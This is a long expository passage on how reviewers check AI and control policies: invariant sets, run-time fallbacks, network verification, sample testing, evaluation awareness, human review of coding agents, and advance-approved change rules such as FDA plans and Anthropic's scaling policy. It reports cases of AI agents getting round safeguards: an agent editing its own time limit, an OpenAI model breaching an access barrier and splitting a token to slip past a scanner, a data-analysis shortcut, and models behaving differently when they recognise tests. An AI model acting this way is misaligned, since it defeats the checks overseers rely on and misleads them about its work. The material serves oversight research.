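A reviewer can sometimes check a policy against every history at once. For example, the gap that grows by 20% a step might receive a shock of −0.3, 0 or 0.3 each time. As in the tube example, the policy u = −0.794x leaves 0.406 of the gap after each step, before the shock is added. A gap of size at most 1 therefore becomes at most 0.406 + 0.3 = 0.706, so a gap that starts between −1 and 1 stays in that range. This calculation covers all 531,441 histories of 12 shocks and every longer history.

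Such a range is an *invariant set*, a set of states that the system never leaves under the policy. If every state in the set is safe, a system that starts there stays safe.

A *barrier certificate* proves the same thing with a function of the state. The function must be zero or less at every permitted starting point and positive at every unsafe state, and no step may take it from zero or less to a positive value. The function v² − 10d works for the car approaching an obstacle, where v is its speed and d its distance from the obstacle. At 15 m/s and 40 m it equals −175. Its value stays constant under full braking, so a car that always starts full braking before the value turns positive will stop in time. The same condition served earlier as a terminal constraint.

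A certificate is generally much easier to check than to find, and a complicated system may have no simple one. Like the guarantee a tube gives, a certificate's proof holds only while the shocks stay within the assumed limits.

### Checking a simple fallback

The designers can also leave the complex controller unverified and add a simple one that overrides it when necessary. Engineers call this *run-time assurance*.

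Suppose a neural network drives the car at 20 m/s and chooses a new action every half second. Before each action, a short program calculates whether the car could still stop in time afterwards. At 52 m from the obstacle, the network chooses to hold the car's speed. This would leave 42 m, and the car needs 40 m to stop, so the program allows it. Half a second later, the network chooses the same action, which would leave only 32 m. The program applies the brakes instead, and the car stops 2 m from the obstacle.

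The reviewer now has to check the brakes, the distance sensor and a few lines of code, but doesn't have to predict what the network will propose. This works only if a safe action is always available and the override comes early enough to use it. An aircraft, for example, can't stop in the air the way a car can stop on the road. The fallback also prevents only the harm its designers had in mind, and if it overrides the network too often, the car may be useless even though it is safe.

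### Reading the planner's instructions

A receding-horizon controller's policy follows from its model, objective, constraints and horizon. These may fit on a page, so a reviewer can examine them directly instead of collecting examples of the controller's plans.

A reviewer who did this for the car with the two-second horizon would have seen the fault before the car moved, because the car needs four seconds to stop.

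Reading the instructions is not enough to check a policy, since a wrong model can still produce the right policy and a search program may miss the best plan. Reading reveals even less about a network trained by trial and error. The reviewer can read the reward used in training, but in situations the training didn't include, the network may act in ways the reward doesn't favor.

### What verification achieves for neural networks

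Some programs try to prove what a neural network will do when it controls a physical system. Such a program starts with a range of initial states and calculates a region that contains every state the system could reach from them. If that region contains no unsafe states, the program has proved that the system stays safe from every initial state in the range.

Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, describe the latest round of a yearly friendly competition between these programs. Four programs took part, and there were 12 benchmark problems. These four show the range of results:

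| Problem | State variables | Control steps | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A quadrotor drone must reach a set height and stay there | 12 | 50 | Two programs proved it; a third could not |
| An aircraft must stay near its course and not tilt too far | 12 | 20 | Three programs found a violation |
| A spacecraft must obey a speed limit while docking | 4 | 40 | No program proved it for the full range of starts |
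| A cart must balance a pole | 4 | About 500 | One program proved it for a reduced range of starts |

The drone result is impressive because the proof covers a continuous range of starting positions and speeds. One program completed the proof in 33 seconds, while another took 58 minutes and had to divide the starting range into 1,024 pieces. The third succeeded only after its users reduced the range to a hundredth of its width in each direction.

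The number of state variables doesn't explain which problems are hard. The docking problem has only four, but its speed limit depends on distance in a way that the programs handle badly. Sasaki and colleagues suspect that the cart problem is hard because its control steps are so frequent. The program calculates a slightly too large region at each step, and the excess can build up until the program can no longer rule out a failure.

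Designers can make a controller easier to verify by training it to tolerate uncertainty about its state. In a navigation problem, one program took about two seconds to verify a network trained this way and 412 seconds to verify an ordinary network.

The proofs also depend on details of the model. Three programs verified a single-pendulum controller that acts every 0.05 seconds. The controller failed in the fourth program, which modeled it as acting continuously.

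The results are essentially the same as in 2025, apart from some faster calculations. None of the networks has more than a thousand neurons or five hidden layers, and large language models are vastly bigger. The programs also need equations for the system under control and a precise definition of failure, and nobody has such equations for an AI system that writes emails or negotiates with suppliers.

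### Testing by sample

Without a proof, the reviewer can run the policy many times and count failures. Suppose it fails once in 10,000 runs on average. The probability of n runs without a failure is then 0.9999ⁿ, which drops below 5% at 29,956 runs. So after about 30,000 failure-free runs, the reviewer can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1 in 10,000. A bound of 1 in 100 takes 299 runs, and a bound of 1 in a million takes about 3 million. If one of the runs fails, the reviewer needs about 47,400 runs in total to support the bound of 1 in 10,000.

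These numbers don't depend on the size of the policy, so the test works as well for a policy with a billion histories as for one with nine, provided the runs are independent and represent the conditions of real use.

That condition is hard to meet. Suppose the policy always fails in a situation that arises in 1 of every 100,000 test runs. A test of 30,000 runs has about a 74% chance of missing it. If the same situation arises in 1 of every 100 real uses, the policy will fail a hundred times as often as the bound allowed. More runs of the same kind won't correct the mismatch between how often the situation arises in testing and in use. Closed-loop tests of catch rules address this by deliberately including unlikely conditions, but they can include only the ones someone has thought of.

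The bound also applies only to the policy the reviewer tested. If someone later edits the policy, the earlier runs may no longer be representative.

### Summaries that mislead

One shortcut is to compare the edited policy's actions with those of a policy that people already trust. Zhu and Chang (2026), in *When Aggregate Alignment Misleads*, tested this in a simulated hotel, using a fixed pricing rule as the trusted policy. Two automatic editors, a language model and a tree-search program, edited a simple pricing table to make it behave more like the rule. Both received only summaries of how the prices differed across 12 combinations of time, remaining rooms and market conditions.

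Zhu and Chang then ran each policy in 5,000 new simulations. The first two distances below run from 0, for an identical mix of prices, to 2:

| Policy | Distance in overall price mix | Distance in situations the trusted policy meets | Revenue per available room |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted rule | 0 | 0 | 108.75 |
| Unedited table | 1.153 | 1.153 | 102.75 |
| Language model's edit | 0.266 | 1.197 | 108.47 |
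| Tree-search edit | 0.214 | 0.328 | 98.91 |

A reviewer who relied on either distance would have preferred the tree-search edit, which earned less than the unedited table. The language model's edit earned almost as much as the trusted rule, although by the second distance it was further from that rule than the unedited table was.

The overall mix can mislead. If a hotel has equal numbers of busy and quiet nights and charges 200 on busy ones and 100 on quiet ones, swapping the two prices would leave the mix unchanged. The second measure is stricter, but it still averages over large groups of situations. It also covers only situations that arise under the trusted policy, and an edited policy leads to different situations because it changes how many rooms are sold.

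A third measure, which compared the price mix within each simulation, did favour the language model's edit, but Zhu and Chang don't recommend relying on any single distance. Their study used one simulator and one main run of the language model, and gave the model five times the search budget of the tree-search program. These limits matter more for deciding which editor is better than for the warning to reviewers, because one counterexample is enough to show that a close match in behaviour doesn't guarantee a good result.

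### When the system can recognise a test

A policy can respond to anything in its history of observations, including signs that somebody is testing it. If an AI system recognises a test and behaves differently because of it, the test does not check the part of the policy that determines its behaviour in real use.

Suppose a system misbehaves only when it believes the situation is real, and it mistakes 10% of tests for real use. Then only about 3,000 of 30,000 failure-free runs are evidence of how it behaves in real use, and they support a bound on the failure rate of 1 in 1,000 instead of 1 in 10,000. If the system recognises every test, none of the runs is evidence.

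Researchers call the ability to tell tests from real use *evaluation awareness*. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured it in 12 language models, using 746 records of conversations and coding sessions, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. Each model had to say which were which. The main score is the probability that a model rates a random test record as more test-like than a random real-use record, so guessing gives 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. In each of the three closed-model families, the newest model scored highest.

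Li and colleagues measured what the models can do when asked directly, but a model may never use this ability unprompted. The models may also have answered dishonestly, and the public records of real use may differ from any company's actual traffic. So the scores show that recognition is possible, but not how often it changes behaviour.

Some evidence suggests that models distinguish tests from real use without being asked to. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that the internal activity of all six models it examined differed between test and real prompts, enough for a simple statistical classifier to separate them with a score above 0.7. Models also sometimes mention while reasoning that they might be in a test. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reports that Claude Sonnet 5 does this significantly more than earlier models.

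The effect on behaviour is harder to measure but seems modest so far. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, quotes Anthropic's account of an experiment in which researchers suppressed the model's internal signs of evaluation awareness. The model then cooperated somewhat more with misuse and harmful instructions, while most other results hardly changed. Anthropic suggested that the model may behave worse in real use than in tests, or that wondering whether it is being tested may be part of how it recognises misuse, in which case it would also wonder this in real use. In its report on Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic again describes the effects as modest but worth watching.

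Evaluation awareness has already made some results unusable. Anthropic withheld the full results of one set of tests on Claude Haiku 4.5, including a blackmail scenario, because the model often recognised that it was being tested. In a passage that Simon Willison quotes, the company says it didn't trust the results to represent how the model would behave in a real emergency of that kind. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* also mentions an outside evaluator that declined to assess a leading model's alignment for the same reason.

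The UK AI Security Institute now measures both whether models can recognise its tests and whether they are willing to sabotage safety research, as Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) describe in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access to Maintain State of the Art* (2026) argues that outside evaluators need access to a model's internal workings, because models' awareness of being evaluated increasingly affects tests that examine only outputs. More realistic tests should also help, but some behaviours may depend on conditions so specific that no practical amount of testing would reveal them. Reviewers can also keep monitoring a system in real use after they approve it, but by then its failures can cause real damage.

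## How people review the plans of AI agents today

An AI *agent* is a language model connected to tools, such as a web browser or a file system, that let it carry out a task as well as describe how to do it. People review its work in three main ways. They can approve a written plan before the agent starts, approve each action just before the agent takes it, or let the agent run and interrupt it when something looks wrong.

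Suppose a small firm asks an agent to archive last year's invoices. The agent proposes to copy them to a backup drive, check the copies and delete the originals. Halfway through the copying, the drive fills up, and the agent decides to make room by deleting an older backup:

| Form of review | What the reviewer sees | What the reviewer knows about the deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Plan approval | Three steps, before the work starts | Nothing, because the plan didn't include it |
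| Step approval | Each command, just before it runs | One more request, among dozens of routine ones |
| Live monitoring | A running record of commands and results | A line in the record, perhaps a few seconds before the files are gone |

### How agents leave the approved path

Most current agents work in a loop. The model reads the task, any plan it has written and a record of what has happened so far, then chooses an action. A tool carries out the action and returns a result, which is added to the record before the model chooses again. The agent commits to one step and then looks at the result, as in receding-horizon control, but its next action comes from a trained network rather than from solving a stated optimisation problem. Even when a person has approved the plan, it is only part of the text the model reads, and usually nothing forces the agent to follow it.

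*The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026), a report for the research institute Data & Society, describes how agents revise their plans when they run into errors or have to fill in missing information. One of its examples is The AI Scientist, a program that the company Sakana AI built to automate research. When its experiments ran past a time limit, the program tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiments faster.

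Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a similar case inside the company involving its coding agent, Claude Code. After failing to upload a report to an internal drive, the agent tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site, but an automatic check stopped it. Somebody who had approved a plan to upload the report would have had no reason to expect the agent to try publishing it.

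An agent that couldn't replan would be of little use, because it would give up whenever a drive was full. The problem is that the plan doesn't specify which substitutes are acceptable.

### Approving a written plan

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested how well people review an agent's plans. Each of the 248 participants worked through six everyday tasks, such as booking a flight or paying a credit card bill, in a simulated environment. One group could edit the agent's plan, one could correct each action, one could do both and one could do neither. Three of the six original plans were flawed.

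The participants said whether they trusted each plan to produce a correct result. Among the 127 who couldn't edit the plans, trust averaged about 87% for both the correct and the flawed plans, so it gave practically no indication of whether a plan was good. The comparison isn't perfect, because the correct and flawed plans were for different tasks. But people in a pilot study had rated the tasks with flawed plans as riskier, which should if anything have made the participants more careful with those plans.

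In one task, the user wanted two currency exchanges. The plan put both in one step, but the agent could take only one action per step, so it skipped one. At least 80% of the participants who couldn't edit this plan trusted it, and none of them got a correct result. The flawed plan for the credit card was less harmful. It led to the right result 78% of the time when the agent worked alone, so trusting it was more reasonable than the study's scoring implies.

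Letting people edit the plans had mixed effects. It raised the success rate for the currency task from zero to between 10% and 13%, but participants also damaged plans that were already correct. In an alarm-setting task, the agent's success rate without help during execution fell from 95% with the original plan to 75% after participants had a chance to edit it.

The agent still failed in about a third of the 717 cases where it had a high-quality plan, usually because it entered a wrong detail or couldn't produce a valid action. In the travel task, for example, it often picked an itinerary that didn't match the request. Participants who could correct its actions but not its plan succeeded in that task 23% of the time, compared with 6% for those who could correct neither.

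He and colleagues conclude that involving people helps more consistently during execution than during planning. This seems plausible, but most of the evidence comes from the travel task. Across all six tasks, the four groups had average success rates between 47% and 56%, and the differences were not statistically significant.

The agent used GPT-3.5-turbo, a model several generations old, so current agents should make far fewer of these mistakes. But people may not have become better at reviewing plans. Passi and Singh warn that a highly reliable agent can be harder to oversee, because users become complacent and the remaining failures are harder to notice.

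Participants in the study also couldn't change the plan once execution had begun. A participant who saw the agent skip the second currency exchange couldn't add a step for it. One participant wanted to plan, test, observe the result and then return to planning, which is roughly what adaptive managers try to do.

According to Anthropic, Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval. But a user may reject a plan simply because it isn't what they wanted, so this figure doesn't measure how many dangerous plans users catch.

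### Approving each action

When Anthropic published *Auto mode for Claude Code* in March 2026, Claude Code by default asked users for permission before every file change and every command it ran. Users approved 97% of these requests. Most of the commands were probably safe, so the high rate alone doesn't prove that users were careless.

Anthropic had a research company hire 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. Partway through each session, one ordinary request was replaced with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command came early in a session and about 5% when it came after 50 or more requests.

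Anthropic also gave the same commands to a *classifier*, a program that automatically allows or blocks each action. It blocked 937 of them, or 89%. Human review added almost nothing to the classifier in this test. The testers caught only six commands that it allowed, so requiring approval from both would have stopped 943, or 89.6%.

The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than real users, but the gap is so large that this is unlikely to explain all of it. Anthropic also used the results to justify a change to its own product. Deployers also need to know how many safe commands the classifier blocked, since a classifier that blocked everything would have caught all 1,053 commands. Anthropic's account of the experiment doesn't give that figure.

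Anthropic found a smaller difference in real use when it examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Among those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with the classifier. These percentages don't apply to ordinary sessions, and users who choose different settings may also give the agent different work.

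In August, Anthropic began making the classifier the default for individual subscribers and small teams. If the classifier blocks an action, the agent usually looks for another way to proceed or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in one session, the program goes back to asking the user about each action. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

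Many users had already stopped reviewing each action. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips all permission requests. In June 2026, about half of the active users of the command-line version had written rules that approve commands in advance, and most of these rules were broad enough to let the agent run almost anything.

Anthropic also had two outside companies test its safeguards against deliberate attacks. Trajectory Labs planted malicious instructions in material that the agent would read while working. None of its 720 attempts succeeded against Claude models with the classifier on. But only 0.09% succeeded on average with no permission checks, so this result is better evidence that the models resist such attacks than that the classifier stops them. Apollo Research tested the classifier more directly by inserting artificial attacks into records of real coding work,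 and Anthropic strengthened the classifier in response. On a separate set of attacks that Anthropic never saw, the new version caught about half of those the old one had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old one had caught.

How well automatic review works also depends on the kind of work. *How well can LLMs provide planning feedback in grounded environments?* (Li and Zhong, 2025) tested whether language models could choose the better of two actions. DeepSeek R1, the strongest model in the main comparison, was right every time in a simple grid game and 75% of the time in a game with four rooms. It was right only 56% of the time when choosing actions for a robot arm, compared with 50% for guessing. Newer models may do better, but a model that checks computer commands well won't necessarily do so for physical machines.

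### Approving finished work

Programmers often add another check after an agent has finished: a person reviews the agent's proposed change to a project's code and decides whether to accept it. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten such changes in public projects during 2025. Across 11,429 reviews, the approval rate rose from 30.1% in the earlier half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the later half.

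The reviewers also made fewer comments on particular lines of code, with the average falling from 1.01 per review in the earliest tenth of the reviews to 0.79 in the latest tenth. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over the same months, so the reviewers had not become more lenient in general.

Yu and colleagues think habituation, in which people inspect less after many good experiences, fits this pattern best. But they didn't measure whether the agents' code was improving, and all the main agents received updates during the period. Better code could also explain the fall in comments, because reviewers usually comment on what they want changed. The median time from submission to review also rose from 3.9 hours to 13.5. Yu and colleagues attribute this to longer queues rather than closer reading, though their data can't separate the two.

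### Watching and interrupting

Experienced users of Claude Code seem to rely less on approving each step and more on monitoring the agent as it works. Anthropic studied this using data from late 2025 and early 2026, and CFA UK's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* reproduces its main findings. According to a summary on the website jc-aiwiki, people with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without approvals about 20% of the time, while people with 750 or more did so over 40% of the time. The interruption rate also rose with experience, from 5% to about 9%.

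This could be a sensible change of method, with users watching for trouble instead of checking every command. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* reports that experienced users interrupt more when something seems unusual. But users who approve each action can refuse a bad one without interrupting, so switching to live monitoring should raise the interruption rate even if users are no more alert. The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), another repost of the study, includes Anthropic's caution that some users may simply have changed a default setting to suit themselves.

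The figures also count only interruptions, so they omit mistakes that users failed to interrupt. The median stretch of work before the agent stopped was 45 seconds, which is easy to watch. But the longest 0.1% of stretches grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, and few people are likely to watch a scrolling record closely for that long.

The record of the agents' work can be too long to read. Passi and Singh cite a test in which Magentic-One, a system of five cooperating agents, had to find the two birthplaces of US presidents that are farthest apart from west to east. The agents exchanged 90 messages containing 7,230 words. A reviewer reading 240 words a minute would need half an hour to read them.

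Passi and Singh also observed a computational biology laboratory that was testing agents on routine research tasks. In one task, an agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. It should have calculated averages for each fly and then averaged those, but it used a single fly to represent the whole group. That fly happened to move at close to the average speed, so the answer fell within the permitted error and the scientists at first counted the run as a success.

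Approving the plan wouldn't have prevented this shortcut, because the expected plan was right and the agent departed from it during execution. Checking only the result wouldn't have revealed it, so a reviewer had to look at how the agent reached its answer. This matters to a scientist even when the number is correct, because the same shortcut could give a badly wrong answer with a different fly.

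A good display can make such checks quicker. In another task, an agent had to classify when a fly's leg was on the ground and when it was swinging. The lead researcher plotted the positions of the left and right front legs, which should alternate as a fly walks. If they don't, he can see at a glance that something went wrong early in the analysis. But the plot can look normal even if every label is off by one video frame, a mistake agents can make when they move data between a programming language that counts from zero and one that counts from one.

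The laboratory ran its agents under set conditions and examined the records afterwards, so its fieldwork is better evidence of what reviewers need to notice than of how often they notice it in time.

### Monitoring a sequence instead of single actions

Reviewers can see some failures only when they consider several actions together. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) gives two examples from limited internal use of a model that can work alone for very long periods.

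In the first, OpenAI had told the model to post the results of an experiment only on Slack, an internal messaging service. The experiment came from a public competition whose instructions asked for results on GitHub, a public code-sharing site. The model spent an hour looking for a weakness in the barrier that blocked outside access, found one and posted the results publicly. Earlier models had given up when they reached the barrier.

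In the second, a scanner blocked the model because it detected an authentication token, a kind of password, in the model's code. The model split the token into two disguised pieces that each looked harmless and rejoined them when the code ran, so the scanner never detected the whole token. The model said in its comments to the user and in its written reasoning that it was doing this to get around the scanner, so a reviewer who read those would have known.

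OpenAI paused access to the model and built new tests from the failures. It also trained the model to retain its instructions better during long tasks, and gave users a clearer view of what the model was doing. A new monitor checks the whole sequence of actions so far. It can pause a session and alert the user, who can resume it if the alarm was false.

The company then recreated a small set of situations where the model had misbehaved. It reports that the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and that it rated all the missed ones low severity. One missed action was a command to stop every process the model had permission to stop on a machine. The command did no harm because it timed out before it ran, so the low rating may be partly due to luck.

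OpenAI restored limited internal access and, several weeks later, reported no serious circumvention of the safeguards. This is encouraging, but the company didn't publish how many actions the monitor caught or missed, or how many false alarms it raised. Replaying known failures also can't show how the monitor handles new ones, and the model may recognise that it is being tested.

Showing a reviewer more actions at once does not always improve the review. In *More Rejective, Not More Discriminative*, Han, Yan and Zhang (2026) found that language models checking planned actions before execution rejected more when shown longer sequences, but did not get better at judging which actions to reject. OpenAI's monitor has an advantage over a reviewer of plans because it works while the agent is running and can take into account what has already happened.

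### How long a correction can take

Pausing an agent doesn't undo what it has done. OpenAI quickly withdrew the results its model had posted on GitHub, but several competitors had already seen the method and used it in their own entries. This leak helped other researchers, but a leaked password or medical record would be just as hard to take back.

People may also take much longer to find out. An OpenAI agent reportedly opened non-public files belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, on 18 June 2026. The company learned of this in August, at least 44 days later, and told the Australian government on 10 September, 84 days after the files were opened. A reviewer could have interrupted the agent only while it was still working, so by August the remaining options were to limit further harm and inform the people affected.

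## Rules for change approved in advance

A reviewer who can't keep up with an AI system's actions can approve in advance how it may respond to events, much as a fisheries commission approves a management procedure. People have tried this with the cooling of Google's data centres, medical software that its makers keep updating, and the safety policies of AI developers. The approved rule in the data centres limits a machine, while the medical plans and safety policies limit how companies change their AI systems as new results come in.

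The same four questions apply to each rule:

1. Who takes the measurements?
2. Who decides which result triggers a change?
3. Who may alter the rule itself?
4. What happens in conditions that nobody tested?

### Cooling Google's data centres

An older case shows a company moving from approving each step to approving limits in advance. In 2016, Google and its AI laboratory DeepMind built a program that recommended settings for data center cooling equipment. Operators checked each recommendation before carrying it out. MIT Technology Review's *Google just gave control over data center cooling to an AI* (2018) puts the cooling energy savings at around 40%. But *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) reports that the operators found carrying out the recommendations took too much effort and supervision, and asked whether they could get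 similar savings without doing the work by hand.

By August 2018, a newer program was controlling the cooling directly in several data centres. Every five minutes it took readings from thousands of sensors and used neural networks to predict how different actions would affect energy use. It then chose the actions with the lowest predicted use that met its safety limits. Google surrounded this loop with eight safeguards:

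- **Before each action.** The program estimated its confidence in each possible action and discarded the doubtful ones. It checked its choice against limits set by the operators, and the local control system checked it again.
- **During operation.** Google monitored the system continuously for violations and kept the program in constant contact with the equipment.
- **When something went wrong.** The system switched automatically to a neutral state, with a smooth transfer to avoid sudden changes. Conventional rules were ready to take over, and operators could override the program at any time.

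The operators therefore approved limits and a fallback instead of individual settings. In winter, the program surprised them by producing colder water than usual, which reduced the energy needed for cooling. They didn't have to approve this change separately.

Savings rose from about 12% when direct control began to about 30% nine months later. Gamble and Gao attribute the rise to additional data, but other causes are hard to rule out without a comparison group. Google had accepted smaller savings to keep the program within a narrow operating range. The difference between 40% and 30% is not a good estimate of the savings given up, because the figures come from different systems and periods.

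The answers to the four questions are fairly reassuring here. Sensors took the measurements, operators set the limits, and Google could widen them as it gained experience. Outside the limits, the system fell back on conventional rules that the industry already relied on, which is a better fallback than most AI systems have.

### Learning within limits

Also in 2018, Lazic, Lu and colleagues applied receding-horizon control to a related problem, controlling the fans and water valves on a server floor (*Data center cooling using model-predictive control*). Their controller replanned every 30 seconds.

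The controller began with no useful model of the building, so it spent three hours varying the fans and valves at random. It kept each setting within a range that past records suggested was safe, and limited how far the setting could change at each step. Lazic and colleagues compared the resulting model with two others by letting each run the cooling for about a day:

| Source of the controller's model | Average cost of cooling |
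|---|---|
| Three hours of random variation | 110.2 |
| A week of records from the existing controllers | 117.9 |
| Three hours of taking whichever action looked best | 140.4 |

The week of records contained 56 times as much data, but the existing controllers had kept conditions so steady that the records contained little information about other settings. The planner in the last row learned only as a by-product of acting, and its model produced the most expensive cooling. The tests ran on different days, but the cost ranking was the same at every combination of server load and water temperature that the researchers compared.

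In a separate test, the new controller scored 18% lower than the existing ones on the cost formula it was minimising, but saved only 6% in money. A reviewer who relied on the formula would have overestimated the saving threefold. A version that directly controlled the temperature near the servers saved about 9%.

The fourth question is harder to answer here. Lazic and colleagues note that rare conditions or gradual changes might require further exploration, but didn't study when to begin it. In later work on learned cooling, *AI-Driven Predictive Control for Data Center HVAC Systems*, Chauhan proposes combining reinforcement learning with forecasts and still presents conventional rules as the traditional approach to improve on.

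### Medical software that may change

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) ordinarily reviews significant changes to a medical device before the maker can sell the changed version. This works better for a device that rarely changes than for software that its maker wants to retrain every few months. Under a *predetermined change control plan*, the FDA approves a set of future changes when it approves the device.

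The FDA published draft guidance on these plans for AI in April 2023 and a final version in December 2024, according to King & Spalding's *FDA Publishes Final Predetermined Change Control Plan Guidance* (2024). The current version is FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025). It recommends that a plan have three parts, illustrated here with invented software that looks for bleeding in brain scans:

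| Part of the plan | Example |
|---|---|
| The planned changes | Retrain the software on new scans from the same types of scanner |
| How the maker will develop, test and release them | Release a new version only if it finds at least 90% of the bleeds in 200 new scans that show one, and raises few false alarms on healthy scans |
| An assessment of their impact | Retraining might make the software worse on older scanners, so the maker will report those results separately |

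The maker takes the measurements, but the FDA sees the pass mark before anyone knows the results. The maker can't quietly lower it later, because the FDA approved the plan as part of the device's application. If a new version fails, the previous one stays in use.

The plan covers only the changes it describes. If the maker wanted to use the software for children, or to detect tumours, it would normally have to apply again. The guidance includes a flowchart for deciding when a change needs a new application (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*). Makers can include plans on all three main routes to approval, including the one for the highest-risk devices.

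A plan can still allow a bad result through a series of acceptable steps. Suppose that, instead of setting a fixed pass mark, the plan lets each version's detection rate be up to one percentage point lower than the previous version's. Ten updates could then lower the rate from 92% to 82% without breaking the rule.

A fixed mark prevents this, but a version can still pass by luck. One that really finds 87% of bleeds has about a 12% chance of finding at least 90% in a test of 200. If the maker tries ten such versions, each on new scans, the chance that at least one passes is about 73%. The plan should also limit the number of attempts or require a larger test.

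The FDA's summary of its 2025 guidance establishes that the option exists. It gives no count of approved plans and doesn't show how many makers had used the option by 2026 or how well the updated devices work for patients.

### Safety policies with triggers

The FDA approves devices it doesn't own, but most AI developers' safety policies have no comparable outside party. These policies are voluntary rules under which a company tests its own models and adds safeguards when the models become capable enough to be dangerous. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, and 11 other companies have since adopted similar ones, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund published by the research organisation GovAI.

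Under Anthropic's original policy, certain model capabilities triggered a requirement for stronger safeguards. For example, if a model could help people make biological weapons, the company had to protect it better against misuse and theft. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) publicly committed the company "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable.

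Anthropic activated a stricter set of safeguards under this rule in May 2025, and says the policy led it to develop better filters for dangerous requests.

On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced the policy with version 3.0 and dropped the pledge. The new *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic still commits to its existing safeguards, but security strong enough to stop most state-backed thieves from stealing a model is now only a recommendation to the industry.

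Anthropic still promises to delay a highly capable model in two situations. If it has clear evidence that no competitor is close behind, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risk. If it has strong evidence that all its relevant competitors can make such an argument, it will delay until it matches their safety measures. Neither promise covers a close race against a careless competitor, the situation that worries Anthropic most.

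### Why Anthropic changed the rule

Anthropic's main argument is that one company's pause may not make the world safer. If the company stopped while less careful developers continued, those developers would set the pace of AI development, and the company would lose its ability to do useful safety research.

Anthropic (2026) also gives more practical reasons. The thresholds turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer make a strong case that the risk was low, but the tests didn't show that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial didn't settle the question, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies ended. Anthropic applied the safeguards as a precaution in these cases, but found the uncertain evidence a poor basis for persuading others to act.

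Governments had also moved more slowly than Anthropic hoped, and some of the safeguards needed for more capable models might be impossible for one company to provide alone. Anthropic could have defined those safeguards loosely enough to meet them easily, but said this would defeat the policy's purpose.

Williams and Freund add that the old rule gave the company a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, since doing so could require very expensive safeguards or even a pause. This is a serious problem whenever the party that takes the measurement also bears the consequences of the result.

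The pledge was also weaker than many people had thought. Since 2024, a footnote had allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to reach the same threshold without equivalent safeguards. Williams and Freund doubted that the company would ever pause. They prefer an honest policy to a promise it wouldn't keep, though they think dropping the promise makes the release of an unacceptably dangerous model more likely. They also worry that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own rules.

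Other critics are harsher. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi treats the change as a matter of trust and reports that some people now consider such commitments worthless. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, also by thezvi, describes a later exchange in which the critic Nathan Calvin listed the new policy among his reasons to doubt the company. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied by listing sacrifices the company had made for safety or on principle, such as delaying a model called Mythos.

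A pause could do harm if it only let a careless competitor take the lead. But a promise to pause is useful mainly if it holds when pausing would hurt the company that made it, and Anthropic withdrew its promise before reaching the more demanding thresholds. The government in Kydland and Prescott's example had the same problem with its promise not to build a levee.

### A threshold that keeps moving

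The threshold for AI systems that automate AI research shows how much depends on who may alter the rule. Anthropic has changed or clarified it several times:

| Date | What counts as crossing the threshold |
|---|---|
| March 2025 | Two levels: a model could fully automate entry-level AI research, or could dramatically accelerate AI development |
| February 2026 | One level: a model could compress two years of 2018–2024 progress into one |
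| April 2026 | The same, with progress defined as gains in what AI systems can do and not as researchers' productivity |
| July 2026 | Steady or slowing progress doesn't count, even if it would be far slower without AI |

On 10 February 2026, Anthropic (2026) concluded that its model Claude Opus 4.6 hadn't reached the entry-level threshold, but said that ruling this out was becoming harder and required more subjective judgement than it would like. Crossing the threshold would have required the company to explain how it had dealt with the risk of a model pursuing its own goals. Version 3.0 removed the threshold two weeks later.

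The timing doesn't prove that Anthropic moved the threshold to avoid crossing it, and the company published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6 anyway. But outsiders can't easily tell a better definition from a more convenient one when the same company writes the definition and takes the measurement.

The July change has the same difficulty. Suppose AI progress would have slowed to a third of its usual speed, but AI tools triple it, leaving overall progress unchanged. Anthropic wouldn't consider the threshold crossed. It argues in the July version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* that the trend might simply continue, whereas the threshold is meant to detect a dramatic acceleration. This is defensible, but the company could come to depend heavily on AI to do its research without crossing the threshold.

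A narrower definition also weakens protections elsewhere in the policy. The definition determines which models count as "highly capable", and so when the promises to delay apply. The policy also automatically requires an outside review of a *Risk Report*, the assessment of its models that Anthropic publishes every three to six months, when the report covers a highly capable model and the public version omits important information.

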